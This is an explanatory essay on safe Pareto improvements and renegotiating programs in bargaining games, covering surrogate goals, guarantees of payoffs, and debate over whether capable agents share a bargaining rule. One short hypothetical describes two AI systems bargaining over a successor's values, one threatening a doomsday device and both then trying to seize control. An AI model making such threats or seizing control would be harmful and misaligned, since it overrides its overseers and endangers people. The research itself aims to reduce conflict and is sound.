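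The idea grew out of work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed "surrogate goals" in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about them a year later. In the burning game, for example, player 1 could send a program that responds to a threat against a worthless shed as it would to a threat against valuable property. If the shed is slightly easier to burn, player 2 will threaten the shed instead. Player 2's demands stay much the same, but carrying out a threat now does no real harm.

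*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turned this into a general theory. In its main example, two parties send representatives, who each choose whether to raise a military and whether to make a demand. If both raise a military, each party gets −3 when both make demands and 1 when neither does. When only one makes a demand, its party gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither raises a military, the payoffs are the same except that each party gets 1 when both make demands. If only one raises a military, its party gets 5 and the other gets −5, so neither representative would disarm alone.

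The parties can tell both representatives not to use the military, but to act as if each party would still lose 3 when both make demands. The representatives then face the same payoffs as in the armed game and should play it the same way. If they would have clashed, each party gets 1 instead of losing 3. Otherwise nothing changes. The parties don't need to know whether their representatives would have clashed, but they must assume that the representatives play games of the same form in the same way.

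This method can't help Emma and Felix. It requires a new game that rescales each player's payoffs and makes no outcome worse for anyone. The outcomes (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both efficient, so their payoffs can't change. But a rescaling that leaves Emma's 4 and 1 unchanged also leaves her 0 unchanged. Side payments wouldn't help, because both outcomes already have the largest possible total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that if the players can sell an outsider a security whose value depends on how the game ends, improvements of this kind exist in essentially every game where the total payoff varies.

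### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, leave the demands alone and change only what happens after a clash. Each author starts with a default program, such as one that always demands high, and puts it inside another:

```
program RENEGOTIATE(other_program):
    if other_program is not a renegotiation program:
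        play my default's move against it
    else:
        outcome = what our two defaults do against each other
        if we both list the same replacement for outcome:
            play my part of the replacement
        else:
            play my part of outcome
```

Each program has a list that assigns a replacement to every outcome. A replacement must be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces, and an efficient outcome can stay as it is. If both defaults demand high and both lists replace (0, 0) with (2, 2), both programs demand low and get 2 each. If Felix's default demands low instead, Emma still gets 4.

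When both authors use the same list, the change is a safe Pareto improvement by construction. It is less obvious that each author would choose to make it, since Emma might fear that a willingness to renegotiate will look like weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that she never loses by it if she is certain that Felix's program won't punish her for it. More exactly, whenever the two programs don't end up renegotiating, his must treat hers as it would have treated her default alone, and her default must likewise ignore whether his program can renegotiate. There are then three cases:

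1. Felix's program doesn't renegotiate. Emma's plays its default, his responds as it would have anyway, and her payoff is the same as before.
2. Felix's program renegotiates but lists a different replacement. Both play their defaults, and again nothing changes for her.
3. Both list the same replacement, which is at least as good for her as the default outcome.

So if Emma prefers to renegotiate whenever it doesn't make her worse off, she will. For the proof to hold, each author only has to choose the program that does best on average given their own beliefs, even if they are wrong about what the other has written.

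The assumption seems reasonable, because a program that renegotiates only with willing partners behaves no differently towards anyone else. But the second case is a serious weakness. If Emma's program replaces (0, 0) with (4, 1) and Felix's replaces it with (1, 4), the replacements don't match and both players still get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noticed that players may have to bargain over which safe improvement to adopt.

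### A guarantee of 1 each

To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap. The rule can't pick an outcome if another one in the overlap is better for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand.

Emma and Felix have to agree on a selection rule, much as they would have to agree on a programming language, but they have little reason to fight over which rule they use. If a rule favours Felix, Emma can narrow her set to outcomes that she would have accepted under a rule of her choice.

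Emma can safely add some outcomes to her set. Felix's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is 1, which he gets when he gives way completely. So if the programs would otherwise end at (0, 0), she adds every outcome that gives Felix exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 4. She gets at least 1 instead of 0 if his program accepts one of these, and loses nothing if it accepts none. Felix can do the same, adding the outcomes that give Emma exactly 1. The only outcome they both add is (1, 1).

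The outcomes she adds must depend on Felix's program. Suppose his program would accept either (2, 0.8) or (1, 1), and hers originally accepts only (2, 0.8). If she adds (1, 1) against every opponent, the selection rule might pick it, and she would get 1 instead of 2. So she looks at what the programs would have agreed on, (2, 0.8), and adds only outcomes that give Felix 1 and herself at least 2. If Felix extends his set in the same way, they end at (2, 1).

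The main theorem is that each player does at least as well, by their own beliefs, with a program extended like this as without the extension. If both players extend their sets whenever it costs them nothing, each gets at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Programs that never renegotiate treat a renegotiating program as they would treat its default.
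- Each player is certain that the other side won't respond to the extension by withdrawing outcomes. The other side may only add outcomes of the same kind.
- If the overlap grows by outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the old choice, the selection rule's new choice is at least as good for everyone too.

Emma and Felix can reach (1, 1) by using a shared random number so that both demand low half the time and both demand high the other half. They might deliberately waste half their chances this way because of what each believes about the other's program. Suppose Emma thinks Felix's program may well accept (4, 1). If she also offers (2.5, 2.5), the selection rule might produce that outcome instead, and Felix would have a reason to withdraw (4, 1). She may therefore prefer to offer him no more than 1, and he may reason the same way about her. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that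 in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, players with certain beliefs get nothing beyond the guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee is valuable only in games where even giving in completely is better than a clash. This is true of the cinema game, but not of the other earlier games discussed below.

| Game | Payoffs after a clash | Lowest efficient payoffs | Guaranteed gain |
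|---|---|---|---|
| Emma and Felix's demands | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ann and Ben's cinema | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Alice and Bob's Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | none |
| Hot-dog sellers without payments | 300, 100 | 240, 80 | none |
| Dividing $10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | none |

Ann and Ben each prefer the other's film to an evening alone, so they can't end up below (4, 3). When two players divide $10, by contrast, one can demand everything and leave the other with the same payoff as a clash. The guarantee matters most when a clash is a disaster. If Emma and Felix each lost 100 when both made high demands, each would still be sure of 1.

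A fairness rule has to specify an outcome, and both authors have to adopt it or at least make concessions to someone who hasn't. Renegotiation requires neither, and it doesn't need an exchange rate between utilities, since rescaling Emma's payoffs rescales her guarantee with them. But it doesn't settle who should get the 4, because each player's payoff can still be anywhere from 1 to 4. Armstrong's rule gives each player what the other considers fair for them, so it also leads to (1, 1) if Emma and Felix each think it fair to get 4.

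Two players can both gain from renegotiating even if they still disagree about the right share. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. The versions of these systems that can renegotiate make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both systems try to seize control without the device. Both are better off than if the device were triggered.

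### Will capable agents settle on the same rule?

None of this would matter much if capable agents all came to use the same bargaining rule. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues against relying on that. It criticizes a popular policy, much like Yudkowsky's, of demanding a fair share and refusing unfair demands often enough that agents don't gain by making them.

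In Emma and Felix's game, a program with this policy would give way to a fixed high demand slightly less than 62.5% of the time. Felix would then average just under 2.5 by insisting on 4, so he would have no reason to insist if he knew he was facing this program. But he has to write his program without knowing which program it will face. If he thinks half of all programs follow this policy and the other half always give way, a fixed high demand earns him about 3.25 on average.

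DiGiovanni argues that the policy settles bargaining only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that the other side chooses its program as a best response to yours. But you aren't choosing yours as a best response to theirs, because that would make you exploitable, and they may reason the same way.

The other possibility is that nearly all capable agents adopt the fair policy independently. If they have to commit before communicating, this would require something like Yudkowsky's view from 2009, that agents who share a decision procedure can treat their own choice as settling everyone's. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will share one:

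- Agents may face important negotiations long before they have become as capable as they could be.
- Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model a situation differently or notice different evidence about each other.
- The best way to bargain depends on whom you meet. Agents with different histories or expectations may therefore learn different methods, and each method may be the best one for its own surroundings.

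The piece also argued that agents who consider only the causal effects of their choices needn't lose out to agents who treat their choices as linked to those of others, because they can commit in advance to any policy that benefits them. One reader thought this was inconsistent with the rest of the piece, since committing to act like linked agents should make their bargaining problems disappear too. DiGiovanni answered that such commitments help when others see them and respond. If the other side chooses its demand before it can see yours, your commitment to a fair demand can't influence it, so there is no similar pressure to make one. Even an agent that treats its choices as linked to those of others has no particular reason to think that everyone it meets is linked to it.

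The same reader suggested that agents could have simpler reasons to avoid excessive demands. They might read the other side's code and see that it rejects such demands, or know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni granted that both reasons matter. But an agent that commits to a high demand can hope that the other side will read its code and give way. And if some agents have already committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

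DiGiovanni's argument is the stronger one for program games, where the players submit their programs simultaneously and neither can adjust to the other's. But it shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed, not that clashes will be common. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

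### Does a softer landing encourage higher demands?

A safe Pareto improvement helps both players if their defaults stay the same. But authors who know that a clash will cost less may choose different defaults. If both programs renegotiate from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the authors are in effect choosing demands in this game:

| | Felix demands high | Felix demands low |
|---|---|---|
| **Emma demands high** | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
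| **Emma demands low** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

A high demand is now never worse than a low one. Suppose each author thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will demand low. Without renegotiation, a high demand is worth 1.2 on average and a low one 1.3, so both demand low and get 2. With renegotiation, a high demand is worth 1.9, so both demand high and get 1. The theorem still holds, since each gets the guaranteed 1, but this is half of what they would have got without the option to renegotiate.

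The 2026 agenda compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and treats it as unsolved. Anyone who expects the problem has a reason not to renegotiate. Felix expects 4 if he believes that Emma would give way without renegotiation, but he gets 1 if he agrees to renegotiate and she responds by demanding high. So he may agree only if he knows that agreeing won't raise her demand.

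DiGiovanni describes two ways to make this condition precise. "Participation independence" requires that Emma's demand be the same as if Felix had refused to renegotiate. Program games meet this requirement automatically, because the authors choose their programs independently. "Foreknowledge independence" requires that her demand be the same as if she had known in advance that he would refuse. An author who demands 60% whatever the other side does, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of renegotiation, meets the first requirement but fails the second, as do Emma and Felix in the example above.

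It isn't clear which condition players should insist on. The first is enough for the 2024 theorems, since once Emma has chosen her demand, Felix can't lower it by refusing. But the first condition doesn't prevent both authors from starting with higher demands. The second would, although DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring it is less clear.

Either condition is hard to check outside a program game, because it concerns what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Even in a program game, Felix can read what Emma's program would do against other programs, but not what she would have written if she had expected less of him. The agenda suggests that surrogate goals might be easier to verify, since the other side would only have to confirm that an agent's goals have changed. But the order may matter, because an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal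 can choose high demands, knowing that threats will no longer hurt it.

The agenda lists other gaps in the 2024 results. The theorems assume that players commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when one player commits first and tries to influence the other, but DiGiovanni wants to check this more carefully. Players might also respond to crude facts about each other. For example, an author whose program refuses to renegotiate could decide to bargain harder against every program that does renegotiate, which would violate the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

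The extended programs also have a flaw, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out, according to the agenda. Emma's program offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates, however aggressively. Suppose Felix's program would have accepted (2.5, 2.5). He could instead have it accept only outcomes that give Emma at most 1. If her program accepts (1, 4), he gets 4, and if it doesn't, her extension still gives him 1 instead of 0. This gives him a reason to narrow his set, which the theorem assumes he won't do. The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to programs that haven't narrowed their sets in response to it. DiGiovanni thinks this should be straightforward but had not confirmed it formally when the agenda came out.

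The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a later post, from 2026, that revisits why an agent might refuse to take part. Besides higher demands and disagreement over which improvement to adopt, the post considers what joining or refusing signals about how aggressive an agent is.
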